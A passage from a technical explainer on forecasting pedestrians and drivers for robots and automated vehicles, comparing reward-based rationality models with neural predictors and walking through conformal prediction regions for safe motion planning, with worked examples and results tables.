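| Uneven sense of distance | She minds cars ahead and behind more than cars beside her |
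| Limited controls | Her limits on acceleration and turning are half as large |
| Blind-spot-protective | She dislikes having a car in her blind spot |
| Panicking | She has limited controls and stops at once if a car is less than two car lengths behind |
| Aggressive | She wants to be just in front of the robot |

They first trained both predictors from scratch on encounters with the altered drivers, using idealised data for the network where they could. The rationality model did better when data were scarce. With enough data the network matched it for most drivers but never did better, even though the network could in principle represent behaviour that the rationality model couldn't.

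The reason lay in the robot's planner, which looks only a few steps ahead. The rationality model predicts that the aggressive driver will slow down more than she really does. That error makes the planner choose to merge in front, which is not the best choice over the next few steps but earns more over the whole drive than waiting. Given a network's better forecast, the same planner waits and earns less. The model's error happens to offset the planner's short-sightedness here, but Swamy and colleagues warn that the two might combine badly in other tasks. They expect a network with plenty of the right data to do better in general.

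The score is the robot's total reward, which combines progress with keeping clear of other cars. A robot may score well even if it pulls in front of an aggressive driver because it wrongly predicts that she will brake, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the robot is safer.

They then trained both predictors on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones. The rationality model transferred better to the short-sighted, limited, panicking, aggressive and obstructed-view drivers. Both predictors kept their performance with the lane-predicting and blind-spot-protective drivers, who behave much like the original in this task. However, three of the five drivers where the rationality model did better are slower, which makes it easier to merge in front of them. To do well around the panicking driver, the rationality model only had to keep predicting that people make room, while the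 network's forecasts got worse because her motion differed from its training data.

The choice of task matters too. In an earlier version, the robot approached the driver from behind and tried to get them to move out of its lane. Almost any forecast, including most wrong ones, produced the right plan, so the researchers designed the merging task to make the right plan depend on the driver's reaction. They describe their results as "a few data points" based on hypothetical human behaviour, which seems fair.

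### The same kind of model on a German motorway

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested a reward-based driver model on real drivers. They rebuilt the model of Sadigh and colleagues and fitted it to 5,581 single lane changes to the left from drone recordings of German motorways. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right lane when it is free, and the model's reward has no term for that rule.

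Siebinga and colleagues fitted a separate reward to each lane change. The fit failed for 2,302 of them (41%), apparently mostly because the fitting moved toward rewarding the driver for departing from her preferred speed. For each of the other 3,279, they placed a simulated driver with the fitted reward in the original scene, where the real driver had changed lane, and gave the simulated driver perfect knowledge of how the surrounding cars would move.

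| What the simulated driver did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed lane | 40.2% |
| Collided with another car | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind another car | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

With the failed fits included, the model reproduced 24% of the recorded lane changes in its training data.

The short planning horizon probably caused some of the failure. The simulated drivers plan five video frames ahead, which is a fifth of a second. Under the experiment's limit on sideways acceleration, moving across a 4 m lane takes more than two seconds, so the drivers begin each lane change without planning to the end of it. A longer horizon might have prevented many of the collisions. The result still shows how little can carry over from a simulation in which the driver and the model share the same reward features.

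Siebinga and colleagues also object to scoring driver models by average distance alone. A predicted path that hits a car in the next lane may be close to the path the driver actually took, so a model can score well even when it predicts a crash.

### New exits, new maps and noisy tracks

*On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) compares the two approaches on recordings of real traffic. Each example covers 40 time steps. The predictor sees the first 10 and forecasts a car's position at the other 30. Its error is the average distance between the forecast and real positions.

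Sun and colleagues used a long short-term memory network, like the one Lindemann and colleagues used, with extra layers that share information among nearby cars. The other predictor is a Boltzmann model of whole trajectories. Its reward depends on speed, following distance, smoothness, distance from other cars and a short-term goal such as a stop sign. They learned the reward's weights by inverse reinforcement learning and took the trajectory with the highest reward as the forecast.

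The researchers then changed the test data in three ways. In the first experiment, both predictors learned from 1,948 examples in which cars left a roundabout by one exit, and the test included all the exits. In the second, they learned from 39,764 examples on one map, and the test used other maps. In the third, they learned from all the maps, and the researchers added noise to the observed tracks at test time.

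| Change | Network, familiar data | Network, changed data | Learned reward, familiar data | Learned reward, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exits | 0.527 m | 2.96 m | 0.721 m | 0.80 m |
| New maps | 0.367 m | 1.69 m | 0.822 m | 1.06 m |
| Noisy tracks | 0.356 m | 7.09 m | 0.819 m | 1.04 m |

The network was clearly better on familiar data, so an engineer who tested the two predictors only on such data would always have chosen it. After the change, the network's error was 4.6 to 20 times as large, while the learned reward's error never grew by more than 30%.

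At new exits, the network predicted sharp turns towards the exit in its training data, or paths that went straight through obstacles. Sun and colleagues think such networks often rely on a clue that usually accompanies the real cause. For example, a network may learn to predict braking once the brake light is on, without learning when a driver needs to brake. A model that includes the rule that drivers stop at stop signs can predict braking there without the light. Even on familiar data, many of the network's worst forecasts were for cars that had stopped at a sign or in a queue, which it predicted would move off.

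However, the comparison leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is predicting which exit each driver will take from the roundabout. Sun and colleagues gave both predictors each car's route, which removes much of the multi-modality. The routes to two exits at right angles are 28 m apart once a car has gone 20 m past the point where they split, so predicting the wrong exit would produce a far larger error than any in the table. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about timing, such as whether a driver gives way or goes first.

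The route also helped the learned reward more than the network. The reward-based predictor can't leave the route it is given, whatever its weights, but the network can and did. Part of the gap at new exits may therefore come from this hard constraint rather than from a theory about what drivers want. Testing a network that forecast only how far the car moves along its route would have separated the two effects. The constraint also caused errors when the recordings contained a wrong route, because the reward-based predictor followed it.

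This may also help explain why a learned reward looks so much better here than in the study by Siebinga and colleagues. Their simulated drivers had to decide whether to change lane, and most decided wrongly. Sun and colleagues' predictor was given the route, and it also had a longer horizon and a richer reward.

The noise test is the least convincing of the three. The noise had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so most of it was a constant offset, which is an odd way to model sensor noise. The network also had not been trained on noisy tracks, although adding noise to training data is a common and easy way to make a network tolerate it. Sun and colleagues accept that better training could improve the network, but argue that it would still have problems with unfamiliar situations and rare events.

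### Deciding when to switch

If the network is better on familiar data and the learned reward is better elsewhere, a car could switch between them. It would then have to detect when the network's forecast is bad, and Sun and colleagues tried four ways of doing this.

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The car switches to the learned reward when five such networks make conflicting predictions of where the other driver will end up. This approach performed worst in the first and third experiments because the networks often made the same wrong prediction. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training method leads the networks to similar solutions.

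The second method trains a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network generates examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. The car uses the second network to check whether a driver's recent motion resembles the training data. This check uses only the motion, not the map, so it can fail to flag a car that approaches a new exit in an ordinary way.

The third method is a classifier that takes both the situation and the forecast as input. Sun and colleagues trained it only on the network's forecasts for familiar data, labelling a forecast as bad if its error was more than two standard deviations above the average. The classifier also did well on the changed data. They attribute this to bad forecasts sharing obvious signs wherever they occur, such as leaving the road or passing a stop sign without stopping.

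The fourth is an online test that Sun and colleagues took from Fisac and colleagues' work on model confidence. The car waits, compares the driver's movements with the forecast, and switches if those movements were too improbable under the forecast. Sun and colleagues tried waits of 5 and 30 steps.

| Rule | Error at new exits | Error on new maps | Error with noisy tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the network | 2.96 m | 1.69 m | 7.09 m |
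| Always use the learned reward | 0.80 m | 1.06 m | 1.04 m |
| Ensemble | 1.27 m | 0.94 m | 2.27 m |
| Generative adversarial network | 0.91 m | not reported | 1.46 m |
| Classifier | 0.68 m | 0.74 m | 1.06 m |
| Online test, 5 steps | 0.82 m | 0.85 m | 1.52 m |
| Online test, 30 steps | 0.62 m | 0.64 m | 0.90 m |

The 30-step test identified bad forecasts with 100% accuracy, but the forecasts are only 30 steps long, so its result comes after the forecast period has ended. Its row is best read as a rough lower bound on the error that switching between these two predictors could achieve. That bound is well below the error of either predictor alone, so combining them could improve predictions.

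The 5-step test produces a result after a sixth of the forecast period, but it is much less reliable. With noisy tracks, it chose correctly 94.6% of the time, but its average error was still about 50% higher than that of the learned reward alone. The network's forecasts on those tracks were so bad that a few wrong choices added a lot to the average error. For example, if a switch keeps the network's forecast in one random case out of 20, and the network is 6 m worse on average, the overall error rises by 0.3 m.

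The classifier was the best of the methods that don't have to wait. It beat both predictors at new exits and on new maps, and came within 2 cm of the learned reward's error on noisy tracks. On familiar data it was almost as accurate as the network, with an error of 0.538 m against 0.527 m in the first experiment. Sun and colleagues had hoped for a combination that beats both predictors on both familiar and changed data. This happened only in the 30-step test and in the 5-step test on new maps.

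A classifier that spots absurd forecasts will miss plausible ones that are wrong. For example, a forecast that a woman at a kerb will wait looks plausible even if she then crosses. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the online test as a fallback alongside a faster method. They didn't let a car act on any of these forecasts, so we can't tell from the study whether lower error would have led to safer driving. The merging experiment is a good reason not to assume it would.

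They also suggest using the reward-based predictor to generate extra training examples of unfamiliar situations for the network. A car would then need only the network on the road, though the network would also learn any errors in the reward.

### Current networks in new places

The networks in both experiments are far behind today's, but the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) concludes that forecasters trained on one dataset still don't generalise well to others. It adds that datasets differ so much in format and content that researchers have rarely been able to measure the problem properly. That has begun to change with shared test protocols such as UniTraj, which both *RetroMotion* (2025) and *HetroD* (2026) follow.

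Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*. They cut QCNet, a strong modern forecaster, from 7.66 million parameters to 1.35 million to make the work feasible. They trained a copy on each of 24 datasets, which cover city streets, motorways and pedestrian areas. They then tested each copy on the 23 other datasets without adapting it, for a total of 552 combinations.

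They also tried to predict how badly a network will do before testing it. A second network compresses each traffic scene into 32 numbers per road user. They summarise each dataset as a normal distribution over those numbers and compute the KL divergence from the test dataset to the training dataset. The divergence is generally large when the test data contain situations that are rare or missing in the training data. Its rank correlation with the forecasting error was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both always rank the combinations in the same order. Differences in average speed alone gave a correlation of 0.62.

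The measure is useful for choosing training data. For each test dataset, Westny and colleagues picked one of the others to train on by several rules, and compared the resulting error with that of the best possible choice:

| Rule for choosing the training data | Average excess over the lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| Smallest divergence | 21% |
| Closest average speed | 70% |
| Largest dataset | 243% |
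| Random choice | 667% |

Training on the largest dataset gave, on average, more than three times the error of training on the best one, so a large dataset from the wrong kind of place is a poor substitute for one from the right kind. Transfer also depends on direction. Networks trained on Waymo's large collection of American driving did well on many other datasets, but only two of the others produced networks that made reasonable forecasts on Waymo's. Transfer from city streets to motorways was harder than the reverse.

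These errors aren't comparable with Sun and colleagues' because QCNet proposes six trajectories and the score counts only the closest one, over three seconds. This is a reasonable way to check whether a forecast covers several modes, but a car can't know in advance which of the six will be closest. Pedestrian forecasts score especially well by this measure. Someone walking at 1 m/s moves only three metres in that time, so at least one of the six guesses will often land near her. Westny and colleagues found that several networks trained on other kinds of traffic did surprisingly well on pedestrian data, and they advise caution about the result for this reason.

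Some of the accuracy lost in a new place comes from differences in sensing rather than in how people behave. *HetroD* tests two other leading networks, MTR and Wayformer, on drone recordings of streets shared by cars, scooters and pedestrians. Both do best on the dataset they were trained on and much worse elsewhere, and the drop is especially large when a network trained on drone footage has to work from a car's own sensors. A drone has everyone in view all the time, while a car loses sight of people behind other vehicles and records their tracks in fragments, so the forecaster's input differs even when people move in the same way.

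A predictor's error doesn't always rise much at a new site. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) tests CS-LSTM, an older network, on an expressway in Nanjing, away from the site its training data came from. Its error over five seconds rises from 0.803 m to 0.917 m, or 14%. Its error is larger in Chongqing than in Nanjing. The error of the paper's own model rises only 2% to 8% in Nanjing, though developers' comparisons tend to favour their own models. Every recording is of the same manoeuvre, a lane change after a crash, which probably keeps the differences between sites small. Sun and colleagues' network was trained on one exit of one roundabout, so its fivefold increase in error is probably near the high end.

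These newer results support Sun and colleagues' finding that networks lose accuracy away from their training data. They don't show whether a learned reward would still do better there, because Westny and colleagues tested only QCNet and *HetroD* reports only on its two networks. A modern network's half a million training examples also include many more kinds of junction than the 2021 network's did, which leaves fewer places where a rationality model has the advantage.

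The usual remedy today is to train the network a little more on recordings from the new place. Westny and colleagues found that this works better when the original training data were similar to the new data. The extra training can also make the network worse in the original place, and the loss tends to be greater when the two places differ more. The correlation between difference and loss was 0.73, but it rests on only 20 combinations (95% interval 0.40 to 0.91). A company that adapts its cars to a second city would therefore have to test them again in the first.

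Retraining and computing the divergence both require recordings from the new place. An engineer who has those recordings can also run the forecaster on them and measure its errors directly, which is the starting point for a calibrated bound.

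## A robot crossing a crowd with calibrated prediction regions

Conformal prediction determines how much room a robot should give each person by ranking the predictor's measured errors and using one of them as the radius. Lindemann and colleagues combine these radii with model predictive control and prove that the robot keeps a safe distance from everyone with a chosen probability, whichever network makes the forecasts. The proof is short, but one of its assumptions is hard to guarantee, and achieving a small failure rate takes a lot of data.

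### The 95th smallest of 99 errors

Suppose the engineer has measured the error of the predictor's one-second forecast on each of the 99 recorded walks in the calibration set. She wants a radius that the error on a new walk will exceed at most 5% of the time.

If the walks are exchangeable, every ordering of the 99 old errors and the new one is equally likely, so the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This happens exactly when it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error, so the engineer uses that old error as the radius.

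The same argument works for $n$ calibration errors. If $R_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest of them, then

$$P\big(R_{\text{new}} \le R_{(k)}\big) = \frac{k}{n+1},$$

and the smallest $k$ that raises this probability to $1-\varepsilon$ is

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

The first formula assumes that no two errors are equal. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that ties can only raise the probability. The $n+1$ matters most when $n$ is small. With 100 errors, the 95th smallest would give coverage of only 95/101, or 94.1%, so the rule picks the 96th.

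This reasoning doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed or how the predictor works, but the engineer must treat the calibration walks exactly like the new one. If she had trained the network on the calibration walks, its errors on them would be unusually small, and the new error would tend to rank among the largest. She also can't count successive moments of one walk as separate examples, because a prediction that is far off at one moment will probably be far off at the next.

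### Keeping outside the circles

A robot in a crowd needs a circle for each person at each future step. Lindemann and colleagues deal with the number of people by scoring each recorded scene by its largest error. If $Y_{\tau,j}$ is the position of person $j$ at step $\tau$, and $\hat Y_{\tau|t,j}$ is the forecast of it made at step $t$, the score is

$$R_{\tau|t} = \max_j \lVert Y_{\tau,j} - \hat Y_{\tau|t,j} \rVert.$$

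A radius that covers this score covers everyone in the scene at once.

During a run of $T$ steps, people have $T$ chances to leave their circles, and the probability that someone does so at least once can be as high as the sum of the separate probabilities. To keep the total at or below $\delta$, the method calibrates each radius $C_{\tau|t}$ with a failure rate of $\delta/T$, which requires larger circles than a rate of $\delta$ would. For a total of 5% over 20 steps, the failure rate at each step is 0.25%.

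At every step, the controller looks for the cheapest plan that satisfies

$$c(x_\tau, \hat Y_{\tau|t}) \ge L\,C_{\tau|t} \qquad \text{for } \tau = t+1,\dots,t+H,$$

where $x_\tau$ is the robot's planned position and $H$ is how many steps ahead it checks for people. The function $c$ is the safety margin, for example the distance to the nearest person minus the gap that the designers require. The constant $L$ limits how quickly the margin changes when a person moves, and it equals 1 for a margin of this kind. The robot must therefore stay outside every circle by at least the required gap.

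The safety theorem has these conditions:

- Each recording is an independent draw from the distribution of pedestrian trajectories that the robot will meet.
- The robot's actions don't change that distribution.
- The robot knows where everyone has been so far, and it moves exactly as its model predicts.
- It starts at a safe distance, and the designers know $L$.
- At every step of the run, at least one plan satisfies the constraints.

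Under these conditions,

$$P\big(c(x_t, Y_t) \ge 0 \text{ for all } t \in \{1,\dots,T\}\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

This holds because the constraint keeps the margin from the robot's next position to people's *predicted* positions at or above $L\,C_{t+1|t}$. The margin to their real positions can be smaller by at most $L$ times the forecast error, so it can be negative only if the error exceeds $C_{t+1|t}$. The probability of that is at most $\delta/T$ at each step, and so at most $\delta$ over the run.

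The proof uses only the circles for the next step. The later circles help the robot avoid places where it would soon run out of safe plans. The last condition, that the robot always has a plan, is therefore more important than it looks. A car that replans every half second could replace the next-step circle with a worst-case disc, about 0.7 m in radius, covering everywhere a pedestrian can walk in that time. It would then be certain to keep a safe distance at every step, as long as it always had a plan.

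It is hard to ensure that the planner always has a solution. Lindemann and colleagues assume that it does, and argue that this is reasonable when people's positions don't change too much from one step to the next. If the planner finds no solution in some share of runs, the limit on the probability of a violation rises from $\delta$ to $\delta$ plus that share. The theorem also covers only the moments at which the controller updates, not the time in between, when people keep walking.

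### Two simulated crowds

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in ORCA, a crowd simulator in which walkers steer around one another, and in the driving simulator CARLA. Both tests used a social long short-term memory model, which has one network per pedestrian and lets the networks share information about nearby people.

| | ORCA | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 3 | 4 |
| Recordings for training, calibration and testing | 2,000, 2,000 and 500 | 1,000, 1,500 and 100 |
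| Length of a run | 20 steps (2.5 s) | 60 steps (30 s) |
| Number of steps sharing the 5% failure rate | 20 | 30 |
| Result | Pedestrians stayed inside all their circles in 498 of 500 runs | The car broke the safety constraint in 1 of 100 runs |

In the ORCA test, the radius at each step is the fifth largest of the 2,000 calibration errors. If misses at different steps had all occurred in different runs, about 25 of the 500 test runs would have contained a miss. Only two did, probably because a walker who leaves one circle is often outside the next one too. Dividing the failure rate by the number of steps allows for misses that never share a run, so it makes the circles larger than necessary.

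Replanning recovers some of the lost efficiency, because forecasts improve as the predicted moment gets closer. The sum of the robot's squared speeds, where lower is better, averaged 367 when it updated its plan at every step and 414 when it followed its first plan throughout. The paper gives no collision count for this test.

The CARLA test is more realistic, but its controller departs from the theorem in three ways. One is that the researchers divided the allowed 5% failure probability by 30, although the car ran for 60 steps, so the formal limit for a whole run is 10%. They did this because they had few recordings. Their 1,500 calibration recordings would have been enough to divide by 60, but the prediction radius would then have been the largest error in the set.

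The second departure is that the researchers used the same radius for all forecasts made equally far ahead, although the theorem requires a separate radius for each time in the run. These radii were similar, and the researchers used the smallest. Finally, CARLA's car didn't move exactly as the planner's model predicted, so they let the planner violate the constraint, with a penalty, whenever it would otherwise have had no plan.

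They describe the single violation as confirming the theorem, which they say allows at most 5 in 100 runs. But the theorem limits the probability of a violation, not the number in any 100 runs, and one violation in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The result is better read as evidence that a practical approximation of the method works well in simulation. The error bounds themselves held, with pedestrians inside the next-step circles 99.985% of the time, above the guaranteed 99.83%.

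Neither test could show what happens when the first two conditions fail, because the new pedestrians came from the same simulator as the calibration data. They also followed trajectories taken from a test set, so they couldn't react to the robot.

### The average and the set in hand

The 95% in the worked example is an average over both the people the robot might meet and the sets of 99 walks the engineer might have recorded. If she recorded another 99 walks, she would get a different radius with a different true coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that coverage averages at least 95% over such calibration sets, but can be higher or lower for any one set.

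For independent walks and errors without ties, that number follows a known distribution. The true coverage of the $k$-th smallest error behaves like the $k$-th smallest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, which has a Beta distribution:

$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

With 99 walks and $k=95$, the average is 95%, but about 44% of calibration sets give less than 95%, and 2.5% of them give less than 90%. Larger sets reduce the spread:

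| Calibration walks | Average coverage | Highest coverage among the unluckiest 5% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 95% | 85.4% |
| 99 | 95% | 91.0% |
| 999 | 95% | 93.8% |

This matters a great deal to a company that calibrates once and installs the same radius in every car. Chance differences among the pedestrians its cars meet average out, but any error in the radius due to chance in the calibration set affects every car.

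The engineer can ask for a stronger guarantee, such as 95% confidence that her particular calibration set gives at least 95% coverage. With 99 walks, she would then use the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. She needs at least 59 walks for this guarantee, because the largest of $n$ errors gives less than 95% coverage with probability $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n=59$. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the Beta distribution in this way to choose the size of a calibration set.

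Measured coverage also varies by chance with the test set. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) combines the two sources of chance in one formula and points out that a small test set makes measured coverage vary more than true coverage.

### What a small failure rate costs

A failure rate of 5% per run is high for a machine in daily use. If a delivery robot makes 1,000 crossings a day, someone could leave the circle predicted for them on 50 of those crossings. Many of those people would be walking away from the robot, but an operator would still want a far lower rate.

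The ranking rule sets a minimum price for one. The radius is finite only if $k$ is no larger than $n$, which means

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1.$$

With fewer recordings, even the largest error isn't a safe enough choice, and the rule returns an infinite radius.

| Promise | Failure rate per step | Smallest calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for one step | 5% | 19 |
| 5% over 10 steps | 0.5% | 199 |
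| 5% over 60 steps | 0.083% | 1,199 |
| One in a million for one step | 0.0001% | 999,999 |
| One in a million over 10 steps | 0.00001% | 9,999,999 |

These recordings must be independent, so filming one busy crossing for a day may not supply them. With the minimum number of recordings, the radius equals the largest error in the set, so a single odd recording can change it a lot. If the circle is infinite, the engineer can assume a limit on walking speed and use the disc of positions that a person can reach instead, but that brings back the problem of the robot that can't move.

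A rationality model can assign a probability of one in a million from very little data. In the drone example, the Boltzmann model with $\beta=10$ gives a step directly away from the goal a probability of two in a billion. That figure comes from the exponential in the formula, not from observing billions of steps. If there is a 1% chance that the right value of $\beta$ for this walker is 0.05, the probability of the step rises to about 0.24%, roughly a million times higher. Observing ordinary walks gives little evidence about which figure is right, because the two models differ most on steps that people rarely take.

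There is a middle course, which is to assume a shape only for the rare, large errors. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, developed one for floods, where regulators often require a very high level of confidence. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of rare extremes, to the calibration errors above a high threshold $u$. If a share $p_u$ of errors exceeds $u$, the estimated radius for a failure rate $\varepsilon$ is

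$$u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right],$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the tail and $\xi$ sets how slowly it falls away.

The estimated radius is very sensitive to $\xi$. Suppose 5% of a pedestrian predictor's errors exceed 0.8 m, and $\sigma$ is 0.2 m. For a failure rate of one in a million, the radius is 1.7 m if $\xi=-0.2$, 3.0 m if $\xi=0$ and 8.5 m if $\xi=0.2$. With 1,000 calibration errors, only 50 exceed 0.8 m, and an estimate of $\xi$ near zero has a standard error of about 0.14. That could easily be too few errors to distinguish these cases.

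Pasche and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by using the upper end of a confidence interval for the radius. Their guarantee then holds if that interval is valid, which depends on the assumed tail being close enough to the real one. This assumes less than a full theory of why people walk where they do, but a robot company that used it to support a one-in-a-million claim would still be extrapolating far beyond its recordings.

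### One score for the whole walk

Some of the data cost comes from dividing the failure rate among the steps, and later work avoids the division. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, reduce each recorded walk to one number, its largest weighted error:

$$R = \max(\alpha_1 R_1, \dots, \alpha_T R_T).$$

Here $R_t$ is the forecast error at step $t$ and $\alpha_t$ is a fixed weight. Applying the ranking rule once, to $R$, gives a limit $C$ that the weighted error of a new walk stays below with probability $1-\delta$. With that probability, the person is within $C/\alpha_t$ of the forecast at *every* step. This stage needs only 19 recordings for a 5% failure rate, however many steps there are.

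The weights keep the circles for early steps from being larger than necessary. Suppose the predictor is typically wrong by 10 cm at the first step and by a metre at the last. With equal weights, the last step nearly always determines $R$, so the first circle becomes as large as the last. If the first step has ten times the weight of the last, both steps contribute about equally and the first circle has a tenth of the last one's radius. Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights that make $C$ as small as possible on a separate group of recordings. If they used the same recordings to choose the weights and to calibrate, the weights would suit those walks better than new ones, and the recorded walks would no longer be exchangeable with new ones.

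They tested this on the ORCA simulator with 20 steps and a target of 95%, using 50 recordings to choose the weights and 596 to set the radius. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average coverage of whole walks was 95.6%. Dividing the failure rate among the steps instead gave 99.5% coverage and much larger circles.

The same method gave a smaller improvement when forecasting a simulated fighter jet's altitude. Cleaveland and colleagues think this is because the pedestrian errors had longer tails. When a few errors are very large, lowering the failure rate from 5% to 0.25% requires a much larger radius.

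They left planning with these regions to later work. For the controller of Lindemann and colleagues, the natural score would be the largest weighted next-step error in a whole run, because the proof depends only on next-step errors.

Other methods use *copulas*, which describe how the errors at different steps vary together, but Cleaveland and colleagues object that these methods need a lot of extra calibration data. A third option is to adjust the radii during use, as *CoCoNav* (2026) does for robots in crowds, but this controls average coverage over a long period rather than the risk of each run.

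### Calibrating a simple predictor or a theory of people

The ranking argument works for any predictor the engineer fixes before calibration. Vu and Nguyen (2026), in *Safe-Ballbot*, use one of the simplest, which assumes every obstacle will keep its current velocity. Their robot balances on a ball and has to lean before it can accelerate, so it needs early warning. The obstacles in their simulations are discs that turn and change speed at random, not models of people.

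They calibrated each future step separately with a 10% failure rate. The resulting radius was 18 cm for a forecast one second ahead and 61 cm for 2.5 seconds. On new simulated obstacles, coverage was between 89.3% and 91.0%, close to the 90% target. This is reassuring because the 4,000 calibration errors came from only 200 trajectories and so weren't independent.

| Planner | Runs with a collision, out of 30 | Median closest distance |
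|---|---|---|
| Knows the obstacles' future exactly | 0 | 13 cm |
| Constant velocity, no calibrated radius | 7 | 6.5 cm |
| Constant velocity with calibrated radius | 0 | 28 cm |

The calibrated robot took wider detours than one with perfect foresight because its predictor was crude and made large errors. Zero collisions in 30 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 10%. Vu and Nguyen didn't test a hand-chosen margin of similar size, so their comparison shows that a margin helps but not that calibration is the best way to choose it.

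The failure rate applied to each obstacle at each step separately and was not divided among the steps. In a 90-second run among three obstacles, the robot with calibrated radii collided once and the robot without them collided three times. Vu and Nguyen point out that a longer run gives obstacles more chances to leave their circles. In other tests, both robots hit an obstacle that turned more sharply than any in the calibration data.

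Calibration can also correct a predictor that already estimates its uncertainty. In *SPARC*, Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026) forecast the positions of a person's joints with a model that assumes normally distributed errors. They warn that the model's 95% regions can have the wrong coverage if the model is misspecified, so they divide each calibration error by the model's predicted standard deviation for it and apply the ranking rule to the scaled errors.

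If the model were right, about 95% of these scaled errors would be below 1.96. If the rule returns 3 instead, the model was overconfident, and every region becomes about 1.5 times as wide as the model's own. The regions are still narrower where the model predicts less uncertainty, which is useful if those predictions are informative. On one standard dataset, the 10% of cases that ranked highest on one of the model's uncertainty measures had errors 1.79 times the average. The 95% applies to each coordinate of each joint separately, so it doesn't guarantee that the whole body stays within its regions.

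Suppose an engineer calibrates a Boltzmann model that lacks a goal at a side door, 4 m from the model's most likely predicted position. If 10 of the 99 calibration walkers head for that door, the 95th smallest error is one of theirs, so the radius is about 4 m and the circle may block every path the robot could take. The large radius exposes the missing goal, but most of the circle is empty floor. If only three walkers head for the door, the 95th smallest error belongs to someone who went where the model predicted. The radius then stays small and the circle misses everyone who walks to the door, even though the 95% bound holds.

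## Predicting people who may do one of several things

In the side-door example, the calibrated circle either covered a lot of empty floor or missed everyone who walked to the door. Engineers can cut out the empty floor by changing the region's shape. Ensuring that the region includes a rare destination is harder, because a region can miss the same small group of people every time and still satisfy its error bound.

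### Two small discs or one large one

Suppose people coming around the pillar are equally likely to end up 3 m to the left or 3 m to the right of the robot's path, and always land within half a metre of one of those two spots. As at the zebra crossing, a network's single forecast falls midway between them. The forecast is then always wrong by between 2.5 and 3.5 m, so the calibrated disc has a radius of about 3.5 m and an area of 38 square metres. Nobody ends up within 2.5 m of its centre, so half of the disc is floor that the robot could safely use. Two discs with a half-metre radius, one centred on each spot, cover the same people with a total area of 1.6 square metres.

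If the predictor gives a separate point for each side, the engineer only has to change how she measures the error. She takes the distance from the person's real position $Y$ to the *nearest* predicted point:

$$R = \min_k \lVert Y - \hat Y_k \rVert.$$

The ranking rule now returns a radius of at most half a metre, and the prediction region consists of discs of that radius, one around each predicted point. The coverage proof still applies because it holds for any error measure chosen before calibration. But each extra predicted point adds another disc that the robot has to stay out of.

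### Finding the modes in the errors

Many predictors give only one point. Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates*, look for the modes in the predictor's errors instead. They use the first half of the calibration recordings to find the shapes:

1. They estimate how densely the errors fall in each direction and at each distance, by placing a small bell curve on every error and adding the curves up.
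2. They divide the space into a grid and keep the densest cells until these hold the target share of the probability, such as 90%.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the cells around the peaks of the density. It works out the number of groups itself.
4. They fit the smallest ellipse, rectangle or convex polygon around each group.

The second half of the recordings sets the final size of the shapes. Each error's score is its scaled distance from the best-fitting shape, and the ranking rule picks the threshold that enlarges or shrinks all the shapes. Using new recordings for this step keeps the guarantee valid, as it did for Cleaveland and colleagues' weights. The shapes are simple because a planner has to check them quickly. A region taken directly from the estimated density can have any outline, which model predictive control can't handle efficiently.

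In the vehicle test, a simulated car drives straight for half a second and then goes straight on, left or right for five seconds, with equal probability. The predictor holds the car's speed and rate of turn constant, so it always forecasts a roughly straight path. Tumu and colleagues used 3,333 runs to fit the shapes, 3,333 to calibrate them and 3,334 to test them, and aimed for 90% coverage. For the car's final position, a region built from polygons was 69% smaller than a calibrated circle, compared with 67% for ellipses and 59% for rectangles. Average coverage stayed close to 90%. When the region had to contain the car at five moments at once, it was 68% smaller than the region from Cleaveland and colleagues' earlier method.

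This is good evidence that the shapes work when the modes are clear, but the test included no human drivers and only one junction. The shapes also keep the same position relative to every forecast, so at a junction with no left turn, the region would still include a piece on the left. If the calibration recordings came from many different junctions, the turns would end in different places and the clusters would overlap. An engineer could fit separate shapes for each type of junction, but each type would need its own recordings.

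### Calibrating a bell curve during training

Many pedestrian networks forecast a two-dimensional normal distribution for each future step, which a planner can treat as an ellipse around the predicted point. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, try to make these ellipses reliable during training, so that no separate calibration is needed. Let $d$ be the distance from the predicted point to the person's real position, measured in predicted standard deviations. If the forecast distribution is right, $d^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom:

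$$P(d^2 \le c) = 1 - e^{-c/2}.$$

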